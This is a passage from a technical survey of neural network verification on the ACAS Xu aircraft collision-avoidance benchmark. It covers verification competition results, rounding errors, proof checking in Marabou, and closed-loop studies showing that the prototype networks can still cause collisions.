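Even a controller that reads camera images can sometimes be verified over only a few inputs. LinearizeNN, another of the benchmarks, contains a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A second network generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two variables that represent the surroundings. Joining the two networks gives a verifier four inputs instead of every pixel. Nine verifiers decided all 60 instances. However, a proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

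But a network with few inputs can still be hard to verify. The cersyve networks have at most 4,000 parameters, yet of their six true properties, nnenum proved none, NNV proved one, and α,β-CROWN proved all six. Part of the reason may be that a cersyve property has to hold throughout the state space. The benchmark's developers contrast this with ACAS Xu, where most properties cover only part of the state space.

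A benchmark on the stability of a small drone's controller has only six inputs and 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 of its true properties within a limit of about 27 seconds each, but PyRAT proved none of them, even though it had decided every ACAS Xu instance.

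## Do today's verifiers solve the whole benchmark, and are their answers right?

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each decided all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. All three found that the property holds in the same 139 instances and fails in the other 47. The 139 proofs are harder to check than the 47 violations because they come from large programs that use rounded arithmetic, and the competition doesn't require evidence that a separate program could check.

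### Competition results

In 2020 nnenum was the only one of six tools to decide every instance. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three of seven tools did so that year. By 2026 there were 13 tools. The organizers cap the total time limit for each benchmark at six hours, which leaves 116 seconds for each of ACAS Xu's 186 instances.

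| Verifier | Decided in 2025 | Decided in 2026 | Proofs in 2026 (of 139) | Violations found in 2026 (of 47) | Penalties in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | 183 | 184 | 137 | 47 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 183 | 139 | 44 | 0 |
| nnenum | 186 | 183 | 139 | 44 | 1 |
| Bright | – | 179 | 133 | 46 | 0 |
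| ACT | – | 178 | 132 | 46 | 3 |
| NNV | 110 | 177 | 130 | 47 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 161 | 157 | 115 | 42 | 0 |
| n2v | – | 118 | 80 | 38 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 92 | 54 | 38 | 0 |
| Agate | – | 85 | 85 | 0 | 46 |

The median tool decided 179 instances, or 96%. NeuralSAT, which borrows its search method from programs that solve logical formulas, decided three fewer than in 2025. It failed to find violations of φ7, and of φ2 on N1,5 and N5,3. Its developers list the same version for both years, so chance or a change in the test setup may explain the difference.

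Vibecheck is unusual because an AI system wrote its code. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also created nnenum, built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. Experts therefore now need fairly little time to build a verifier that solves the whole benchmark.

The three leading tools finished well within the time limit. Excluding start-up time, the slowest instance listed for Vibecheck took 18 seconds and the slowest for PyRAT took 25. These were φ2 on N3,3 and N4,2, the two instances that only nnenum could prove in the joint test of 2020. α,β-CROWN found a violation of φ7 in 0.4 seconds, while nnenum's exact enumeration had taken 99 minutes. PyRAT proved φ1 on all 45 networks in a little over a minute, while Reluplex had needed more than four days for 41 of them. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since the leading tools ran on machines with 32 virtual processors and a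 graphics processor.

The benchmark can therefore no longer rank the best verifiers, especially as the competition gives no bonus for speed, but it still separates them from simpler ones. SuperSimple, which never splits, decided just under half of the instances, and all of its 54 proofs are for φ3 and φ4. Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. He considers a benchmark of limited value for measuring progress if such a simple tool can solve almost all of it. ACAS Xu has not reached that point, because a tool still has to split well to solve the rest.

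### ReluSplitter

ReluSplitter can make the benchmark harder by turning stable ReLUs in the networks into unstable ones without changing what the networks compute. Any known answer to an original instance therefore also holds for the harder version.

The 2026 set has 120 instances, derived from ACAS Xu and three collections of image classifiers. Some use the original network for comparison. The others use a rewritten network and have a time limit three times as long.

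| Verifier | Decided in 2025 (of 220) | Decided in 2026 (of 120) | Proofs in 2026 (of 96) | Violations found in 2026 (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 171 | 120 | 96 | 24 |
| Vibecheck | – | 120 | 96 | 24 |
| NeuralSAT | – | 108 | 84 | 24 |
| ACT | – | 108 | 90 | 18 |
| PyRAT | 77 | 94 | 70 | 24 |
| Bright | – | 82 | 58 | 24 |
| NNV | 4 | 57 | 51 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | – | 52 | 28 | 24 |
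| n2v | – | 33 | 9 | 24 |
| nnenum | 24 | – | – | – |
| CORA | 6 | – | – | – |

PyRAT decided every ordinary ACAS Xu instance but only 78% of this set, and in all 26 failures it could not prove a property that holds. This is expected because extra unstable ReLUs loosen a verifier's bounds but don't change which inputs violate the property. Even SuperSimple found all 24 violations.

The two years can't be compared directly because the number of instances changed and the developers shortened the time limits. The published totals also combine ACAS Xu with the image classifiers, so readers can't tell from them how much harder the ACAS Xu networks became.

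### The isomorphic and monotonic sets

Two more sets based on ACAS Xu appeared in 2026, each with 50 instances and a limit of about 100 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues had not received descriptions of these sets when they published the results, so the sets' exact properties are unclear. Both sets exist only in version 2.0 of the property format VNN-LIB. This version allows a query to involve several networks, or several applications of the same network (*VNN-LIB 2.0*, 2026).

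The word "monotonic" suggests properties that compare one network's outputs for two inputs. In another benchmark of the same competition, monotonicity means that a larger input must produce a larger output. An ACAS Xu version might require that COC never gets a worse score when the intruder is farther away and nothing else changes. If x and x′ are the two inputs and y and y′ the corresponding scores, a violation would satisfy

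- x_ρ ≤ x′_ρ, with the other four inputs equal
- y_COC < y′_COC

since a higher score is worse. "Isomorphic" probably refers to two networks with the same structure but different weights, whose outputs should agree in some way.

If these guesses are right, the verifier has to analyze two networks at once, with 600 ReLUs instead of 300. Reluplex had the same difficulty with global robustness.

| Verifier | Isomorphic: proofs | Isomorphic: violations found | Monotonic: violations found |
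|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 50 |

The three tools that tied on the original benchmark had different results on the isomorphic set. α,β-CROWN decided all 50 instances, PyRAT 40 and Vibecheck 38. PyRAT proved more properties than Vibecheck but found none of the four violations.

The monotonic set is much less informative. All 50 of its properties are false, so it tests only the search for counterexamples, and four tools found every violation. If the properties do resemble the example above, the violations are not surprising, because the networks only approximate the lookup table and even a tiny dip in a score would count as a violation.

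### Wrong answers in 2026

In the competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. Three tools received a total of 50 penalties on ACAS Xu, but most of these were not for wrong verdicts.

Agate received 46 of them. Its developer, David Shriver, explains that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples produced invalid inputs. Agate's verdicts were still right, because all 46 instances are violated. Agate finished with −6,050 points on the benchmark.

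ACT's three penalties were more serious. It reported violations of φ5, φ9 and φ10, but every other tool that decided these properties found that they hold. Each property needs four separate queries, which ACT may have combined incorrectly, though the competition report does not give a cause.

nnenum's penalty was for φ2 on N1,5, which is violated. It may have called the property true or returned an invalid counterexample, and the published table does not distinguish between the two. In 2025 it had answered this instance correctly.

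A verifier can avoid penalties without being sound. SobolBox answered "holds" 115 times on ACAS Xu in 2026 without a penalty, although its method is unsound. The scoring rewards a correct verdict whether or not the tool has proved it, and a wrong "holds" incurs a penalty only if another tool finds a counterexample.

### Rounding errors

The first known wrong answers on the benchmark came from Reluplex, which reported false counterexamples to φ2 on two networks. Wang and colleagues attributed these errors to rounding. The 2026 results support their finding that the counterexamples were false, because α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and nnenum all proved φ2 on N3,3 and N4,2, which are probably the same two networks.

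Rounding errors arise because computers store most numbers only approximately, so even the order of an addition can change its result. In standard double precision,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

Most units in a network add up 50 products, and a verifier may perform millions of such calculations. The rounding errors usually stay tiny, but they can matter if two scores are almost equal or a ReLU's input is close to zero.

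ReluVal guarded against rounding errors with *outward rounding*. After each calculation, it rounded the lower end of a range down and the upper end up, so the stored range was slightly too wide but always contained the exact one. PyRAT's developers also promise bounds that account for rounding, but only when it runs on a CPU, and in 2026 they chose a machine with a GPU. None of the other tool descriptions in the competition report includes this promise.

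Someone could also exploit these errors. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs to image classifiers that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply to a network that runs with rounding. This is unlikely to affect an ACAS Xu property with a wide margin, such as φ1, but could affect one that almost fails.

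### Which counterexamples count

Rounding can also make a counterexample valid on one computer and invalid on another. Kaulen and colleagues first encountered this problem in 2025, so they scored the whole competition twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

The second version of the rule accepted more counterexamples, which turned many "holds" answers into errors. Across all benchmarks in the main track, penalties rose from 62 to 495. The ACAS Xu results were identical under both versions.

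A tolerance on the inputs can make two contradictory answers both count as correct, because it allows counterexamples from slightly outside the property's input region. If a property holds throughout that region but fails just outside it, one verifier can prove the property while another returns a counterexample that falls within the tolerance.

Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rule for 2026. The input must now satisfy the property's bounds exactly. The organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program and compare the outputs with the condition for a violation:

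- If the outputs meet the condition exactly, the tool gets its points, and any tool that answered "holds" gets a penalty.
- If they miss it by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but other tools are not penalized.
- If they miss it by more, the counterexample is invalid.

For ACAS Xu, 10⁻⁴ on the network's output scale is about 0.04 points on the original score scale. A counterexample to φ3 could therefore earn credit even if one of the turns scored 0.03 points lower than COC, in which case the network would advise the turn. There is no such tolerance on the inputs, so for φ4, for example, the intruder's relative heading must be exactly zero.

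The new rule makes the judgment reproducible, but rounding can still affect it because the organizers' own run of the network is rounded too. The rule applies only to violations, so a verifier has to supply some other evidence for a "holds" answer to be checked.

### What a proof of UNSAT contains

Marabou can record its reasoning as a proof that a second, simpler program can check. Marabou's developers introduced this method in 2022. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and shows how to make the proofs smaller.

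A proof is a tree that repeats the verifier's search. Each branching point is a ReLU split, and each *leaf* is a case in which the verifier found that the linear equations and bounds contradict each other. The proof has to demonstrate that contradiction for each leaf.

Marabou proves that a set of linear equations and variable bounds has no solution by giving a multiplier for each equation. It writes every equation with zero on one side, so multiplying the equations by any numbers and adding them up must also give zero. If the bounds on the variables keep the total below zero, no solution exists. The Farkas lemma, a classical result, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints of this kind contradict each other.

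The small network from the Reluplex paper can serve as an example. Its output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between 0 and 1. The query asks whether y can be 1.5 or more. Call the outputs of the two hidden units p and q. Marabou can first derive two bounds:

- The first unit receives x, which is at most 1, so p ≤ 1.
- The second unit receives −x, which is at most 0, so q ≤ 0.

The output equation is p + q − y = 0. With a multiplier of 1 for this equation and 0 for the others, the total is at most

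1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5.

It should be zero, so the query is UNSAT. The proof consists of one leaf and no splits.

The two derived bounds also need proofs, because they rely on the ReLU function, which is not linear. The proof stores each bound as a *lemma*, with its own multipliers and the rule Marabou used. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its incoming sum is also at most 5, so the verifier can lower an earlier upper bound of 7 on that sum to 5.

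The checker goes through the tree and confirms that each split covers both cases, that each lemma follows from earlier bounds, and that each leaf's total is negative. These checks don't depend on why Marabou chose a particular split or how it found the multipliers. A bug in the search can therefore slow Marabou down or prevent it from finding a proof, but a correct checker would reject any false proof that resulted.

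### Removing unnecessary lemmas

Marabou stores lemmas as it derives them, so some may turn out to be unnecessary. Isac and colleagues therefore work backwards from each leaf, identifying the lemmas that its contradiction uses, then the lemmas that those depend on, and so on. Marabou can delete the rest.

A second step removes lemmas that a proof uses but could do without. In the example, the total of −0.5 leaves some room. Suppose Marabou already knew that q ≤ 0.3 before it derived q ≤ 0. With the older bound the total is at most

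1 + 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.2,

which is still negative, so the lemma for q is unnecessary. The algorithm first tries to remove the lemmas that change the total least, which lets it remove as many as possible from each contradiction. A "global" variant starts instead with the lemmas that depend on the most others, because removing one of these may make many others unnecessary.

Isac and colleagues tested these methods on the 180 instances of φ1 to φ4, using one processor core, 16 GB of memory and a limit of five hours per instance. Every version solved the same 121 instances. The average verification time covers all 121, but the averages for proof size and checking time cover only the 82 in which the property holds. Proof size is the number of leaves and lemmas, each of which has its own list of multipliers.

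| | Original method | Unused lemmas removed | Second step added | Global variant of second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proof size | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 | 53,145 |
| Average verification time (seconds) | 266 | 300 | 295 | 288 |
| Average checking time (seconds) | 66 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Properties proved (of 135) | 82 | 107 | 104 | 96 |
| Violations found (of 45) | 41 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
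| Timeouts | 0 | 29 | 21 | 20 |
| Out of memory | 57 | 0 | 11 | 20 |

Memory was the main obstacle for the original method. An ACAS Xu query has about 600 equations in Marabou's format, so an average proof contains about 180 million multipliers. Storing them in full at eight bytes each would take about 1.5 GB. The instances that ran out of memory presumably had much larger proofs.

Removing unused lemmas was the simplest method and the most useful one for this benchmark, accounting for most of the improvement. It reduced the average proof size by 80% and the checking time by 87%, though verification took 13% longer. The second step made proofs slightly smaller, but Marabou then solved fewer instances.

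The experiment compares only versions of Marabou that produce proofs, so it does not measure how much time Marabou would save by not producing them. The best version left 29 of the 180 instances undecided after up to five hours each. The leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, decided all 180 within two minutes each, though on much more powerful machines.

In some runs on one instance, Marabou finished but the checker could not confirm the proof, and in others Marabou ran out of memory. Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability. Without the checker, the unconfirmed result would have looked like any other "holds" answer. The checker comes with Marabou, however, and a separately developed one would provide stronger evidence.

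Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs of UNSAT as a long-term goal for the competition. For now, the main evidence for its 139 "holds" verdicts on ACAS Xu is that several verifiers agree. That is good evidence against a bug in any one program, but weaker evidence against errors the verifiers share, such as ignoring rounding.

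## Do the ten properties show that aircraft avoid collisions?

The ten properties do not show that aircraft avoid collisions, because each property constrains one network at one instant, and avoiding a collision usually takes a series of advisories from several networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found encounters in which the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly but still comes within 500 feet of the intruder. These findings apply to the prototype networks, whereas the published ACAS Xu standard uses lookup tables.

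### From a single advisory to a whole encounter

In flight, the networks would work in a *closed loop*. Once per second, one of the networks issues an advisory. The ownship then turns or flies on, which changes the inputs for the next second and sometimes which network is used. The ten properties are *open-loop*, meaning they cover one pass through one network and leave out the aircraft's motion.

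φ3, which forbids COC for an approaching intruder close ahead, shows how little a correct advisory can achieve. The aircraft in its region meet within 0.93 seconds. In that time a strong turn of 3 degrees (0.052 radians) per second moves an ownship flying at 980 feet per second sideways by about

½ × 980 × 0.052 × 0.93² ≈ 22 feet.

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. Even with the largest sideways offset that φ3 allows, the aircraft pass within 200 feet of each other. φ3 holds on all five networks for τ = 0, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision is certain whatever the network advises.

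### A collision that no property covers

In one of Bak and Tran's encounters, the advisories cause a collision. Both aircraft are at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second, and the intruder approaches from behind on the left at 1,100 feet per second. If both flew straight, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart.

| Time (s) | Advisory | Distance (feet) | θ (degrees) | ψ (degrees) |
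|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | COC | 61,462 | 165.0 | −17.0 |
| 7 | weak right | 54,540 | 165.5 | −17.0 |
| 29 | weak right | 32,849 | −159.8 | 16.0 |
| 54 | strong right | 7,604 | −120.2 | 53.5 |
| 58 | weak right | 3,418 | −107.0 | 65.5 |
| 60 | strong right | 1,299 | −100.9 | 68.5 |
| 61 | – | 254 | −76.8 | 71.5 |

The ownship turns right by almost 90 degrees, into the path of an aircraft that would have missed it.

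None of the ten properties applies at any point in this encounter, so it would end the same way even if a verifier proved them all. φ1 to φ4 apply only when the ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second. φ5 and φ6 apply only when the intruder is on an almost exactly opposite heading. φ7 to φ10 concern networks for a τ of 5 seconds or more, and τ is always 0 here.

### What the closed-loop studies assumed

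Three groups of experiments use the benchmark networks in a closed loop. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, proved that ten selected encounters are safe. Bak and Tran searched for collisions across the full range of speeds. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed a graded series of tests and ran random simulations of each.

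| | Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Bak and Tran | Sheikhi and Bak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 5 (τ = 0) | all 45 | all 45 |
| Ownship speed (feet per second) | one value per encounter, 100 to 1,146 | 100 to 1,200 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed (feet per second) | one value per encounter, 60 to 1,145 | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's path | straight | straight | straight or a constant turn |
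| Time between advisories | 2 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| Result | all ten encounters safe | collisions | collisions in all eight tests |

All three used turn rates of 1.5 and 3 degrees per second. In their main experiments, both aircraft kept a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the ownship responded without delay.

### Ten encounters proved safe

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues chose ten encounters in which the two aircraft would collide if neither turned. In nine, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because traffic rules normally keep aircraft flying in opposite directions at different altitudes. The tenth is head-on, with both aircraft flying at 600 feet per second.

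The ownship could start anywhere in a rectangle of 10,000 by 400 feet. The verifiers NNV and nnenum moved this whole set of positions forward by two seconds, calculated which advisories the network could issue, and continued separately with the positions for each advisory. In an example with two possible advisories at every step, keeping track of which positions belonged to which advisory reduced the number of sets after ten steps from 781,250 to 512.

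Both tools proved all ten encounters safe. nnenum took about three minutes for each on average, while NNV took 39 hours. In two encounters, the tools disagreed about an advisory at one step, and in simulations the ownship's positions then differed by up to about 1,100 feet. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect the cause is small differences in how the tools calculate the aircraft's motion. Both tools' paths were safe, but the disagreement suggests that a tiny numerical difference can change the rest of a flight.

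An earlier version of the study, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (2021), used the same ten encounters but added the uncertainty later in each one, shortly before the ownship's first turn. For an intruder approaching from directly behind, NNV ran out of memory when the starting position was uncertain in both directions, so the study varied it in only one direction.

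These proofs are compatible with Bak and Tran's collisions because the proofs cover different situations. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that their encounters are not meant to cover the whole state space, and each proof fixes the speeds of both aircraft. In the proofs, the intruder is at most three times as fast as the ownship, while in the collision described above it is almost ten times as fast.

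### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running a network, a step called *quantization*. The network can then receive only a limited number of inputs, so they could have a computer run it on each one instead of analyzing its weights or ReLUs.

The program starts from the collisions and works backwards. A grid of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for angle divides all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeps only the states in which a network would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision. It then repeats this step from the states it kept. If no earlier states remain, the rounded system cannot reach that group of collisions. If the program reaches a state in which the aircraft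 are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision.

The program usually found such a path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. They describe four cases:

| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | What happens |
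|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but too slowly |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship turns into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft start at different altitudes, and the ownship keeps turning right too long |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision |

In the first case, Bak and Tran suggest that the system might need a longer range. The aircraft would have passed about 490 feet apart if they had flown straight, so nearly a minute of turning did not help.

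The fourth case points to a flaw in how the networks represent angles. The switch occurs when the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, where θ jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision.

### How far the collisions depend on the assumptions

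Most of the assumptions favor the system. Sensor noise or a slow response might prevent a particular collision by chance, but they would hardly make the system safe in general. Checking the distance only once per second also favors the system, because it can miss a collision but can't register one that didn't happen.

The speeds matter more. In the first two cases, a very slow aircraft meets one flying at about the speed of sound, which is probably rare. The fourth case is harder to dismiss because its speeds, about 76 and 266 miles per hour, are ordinary.

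The third case is weaker evidence. The final distance was 498.5 feet, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. Bak and Tran also list the sixth value of τ as 50 seconds instead of 40, and the networks switch accordingly in their record of the encounter. Ten of the 76 advisories therefore came from the network for a neighboring value of τ. The correct networks might have advised the same weak right turn, but with such a small margin the outcome is uncertain. The two constant-altitude collisions described in most detail use only the networks for τ = 0, so this mistake does not affect them.

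Bak and Tran checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and proved that no collision can occur when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof applies to the system with inputs rounded to a finer grid, not to the original networks. The part covering aircraft at different altitudes probably contains the same mistake about τ.

Proving the rounded system safe took about a minute with the ownship's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had already proved safety at fixed speeds for HorizontalCAS, an open-source system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu. HorizontalCAS uses smaller networks than the benchmark, so that proof does not apply to the benchmark networks.

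### How often the collisions occur

Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters, drawing speeds and angles uniformly from their full ranges. About 11 in a million ended in a collision when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and about one in 20 million when their vertical separation was changing. In the same-altitude collisions, the ownship averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. One sentence in the paper swaps the two aircraft, but the figures are clear. None of the 150 million same-altitude simulations produced a collision with an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, so they would have missed the fourth case.

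These rates do not estimate the risk in real airspace, where speeds and headings are not evenly distributed. The networks' designers had judged the system by whether it reduced collisions overall in more realistic encounters with sensor noise. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well by this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

Sheikhi and Bak's eight tests, T1 to T8, vary more and more of the starting conditions. T1 varies only the intruder's starting position, while T8 also varies its heading and both speeds. They ran a million simulations of each test. At the same altitude, 8 in a million ended in a collision in T8, close to Bak and Tran's rate. (The caption gives the results as collisions per million, but only the percentages in the column headings make sense, since the smallest possible rate above zero is one in a million.)

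When the intruder flew a constant turn instead of a straight line, the collision rate in T8 rose at least 50-fold, to between 411 and 599 in a million. Sheikhi and Bak note that a faster intruder that keeps turning towards the ownship can always cause a collision, so no system could be safe against every intruder.

They thought in 2023 that fully verifying T8 was infeasible. But all eight tests produced collisions at the same altitude, so a verifier cannot prove any of them safe as they stand and could only determine which combinations of speed and heading are safe. Sheikhi and Bak also propose harder versions with position errors of 100 feet, imprecise turns, delays of up to a quarter second, and a detailed model of an F-16 fighter.

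### Checking the lookup tables themselves

A property violation may come from an error in the network, in the table it approximates or in the property itself. Boniol and colleagues checked the properties directly on the tables of the 2020 ACAS Xu standard, after converting each table into a *binary decision diagram*. This is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, each about one of the 30 bits that identify a state in the table, and the answers lead to an advisory. Many parts of the flowchart are identical, and storing each of these only once reduces a table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any advisory.

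To check a property, the program takes all states in the property's region and removes those with a permitted advisory. If no states remain, the property holds at every grid point. Otherwise, the remaining states are exact violations. Boniol and colleagues confirmed these violations in the original tables.

The results below set the tables, one for each previous advisory, beside the networks:

| Property | Networks | Tables that violate it, by previous advisory |
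|---|---|---|
| φ1 | holds on all 45 | COC, strong left, strong right |
| φ2 | violated on 39 of 45 | COC, strong left, strong right |
| φ3, φ4 | hold on the original 42 | none |
| φ5 | holds on N1,1 | weak right, strong right |
| φ6, φ9, φ10 | hold on the one network tested | none |
| φ7 | violated on N1,9 | weak left, weak right |
| φ8 | violated on N2,9 | none (only weak left applies) |

The evidence suggests that the networks introduced the violations of φ7 and φ8, since the tables for the same previous advisories (COC for N1,9 and weak left for N2,9) satisfy the properties. Katz and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about φ8 from the prototype's table.

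φ5 is different. Its violations occur only after a right turn, while the original property covers only a previous advisory of COC, for which both the table and the network satisfy it. A network that imitated the other tables perfectly would violate φ5 too. This would be a reason to question the property or the table rather than the network.

The results for φ1 and φ2 are hard to interpret because both properties concern scores, while the diagrams store only the winning advisory. Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they adapted them. The two properties have the same verdict on each of the five tables, so they may have checked the same condition twice, for example that the table advises COC. That condition would be much stricter than either original property.

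The comparison cannot always show whether a fault comes from the networks or from the table they imitate, because that table is earlier than the one in the standard. The cause of the closed-loop collisions is also uncertain, because Bak and Tran tested only the networks, and the table might have led to the same collisions. The limited range could affect both the networks and the table, but the jump in θ looks more like a weakness of the networks.

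The diagrams also make it easy to check conditions that relate two inputs. Boniol and colleagues added a property that requires COC when the intruder is directly behind and no faster than the ownship, and this property holds for all five tables. But ACAS Xu combines the scores for several intruders before it chooses an advisory, and the diagrams don't contain scores, so they can handle only one intruder at a time.

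### The ACAS Xu standard does not use these networks

EUROCAE published the standard, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)*, in December 2020, and the American standards body RTCA published its counterpart the same month. EUROCAE's summary of the algorithm mentions lookup tables but not neural networks. It describes one module for turns and another for climbs and descents, while the benchmark networks advise only turns. Boniol and colleagues likewise describe the tables as the decision logic used in operation. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) calls the 45 networks an "alternative design".

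Many publications describe ACAS Xu in ways that fit the research prototype but not the standard. Ladner and colleagues describe the networks as "used to issue turn advisories to aircraft", and *UR4NNV* (2024) presents them as the source of the advisories in the FAA's system. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues say that a compressed network controls an aircraft equipped with ACAS Xu. The International Federation of Airworthiness writes in an article that "modern implementations" compress the table with deep neural networks.

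The confusion may go back to 2017, when Gopinath and colleagues wrote that the FAA was "currently exploring" a version with 45 networks. That may have been accurate at the time, but it doesn't mean the FAA adopted the design. Katz and colleagues wrote that same year that development had so far focused on the lookup table.

Neural compression of the tables was still a research topic in 2026. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that the horizontal table is still too large for a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory. They propose combining a network with a small table of the grid points where the network gives the wrong advisory. The system looks in the small table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

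This method guarantees the original table's advisory at every grid point, however poor the network is. Christensen and colleagues tested it on HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart, whose tables are up to 10,000 times smaller than those for the full standard. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the table. Whether the table's advisories prevent a collision depends on how the aircraft move afterwards.
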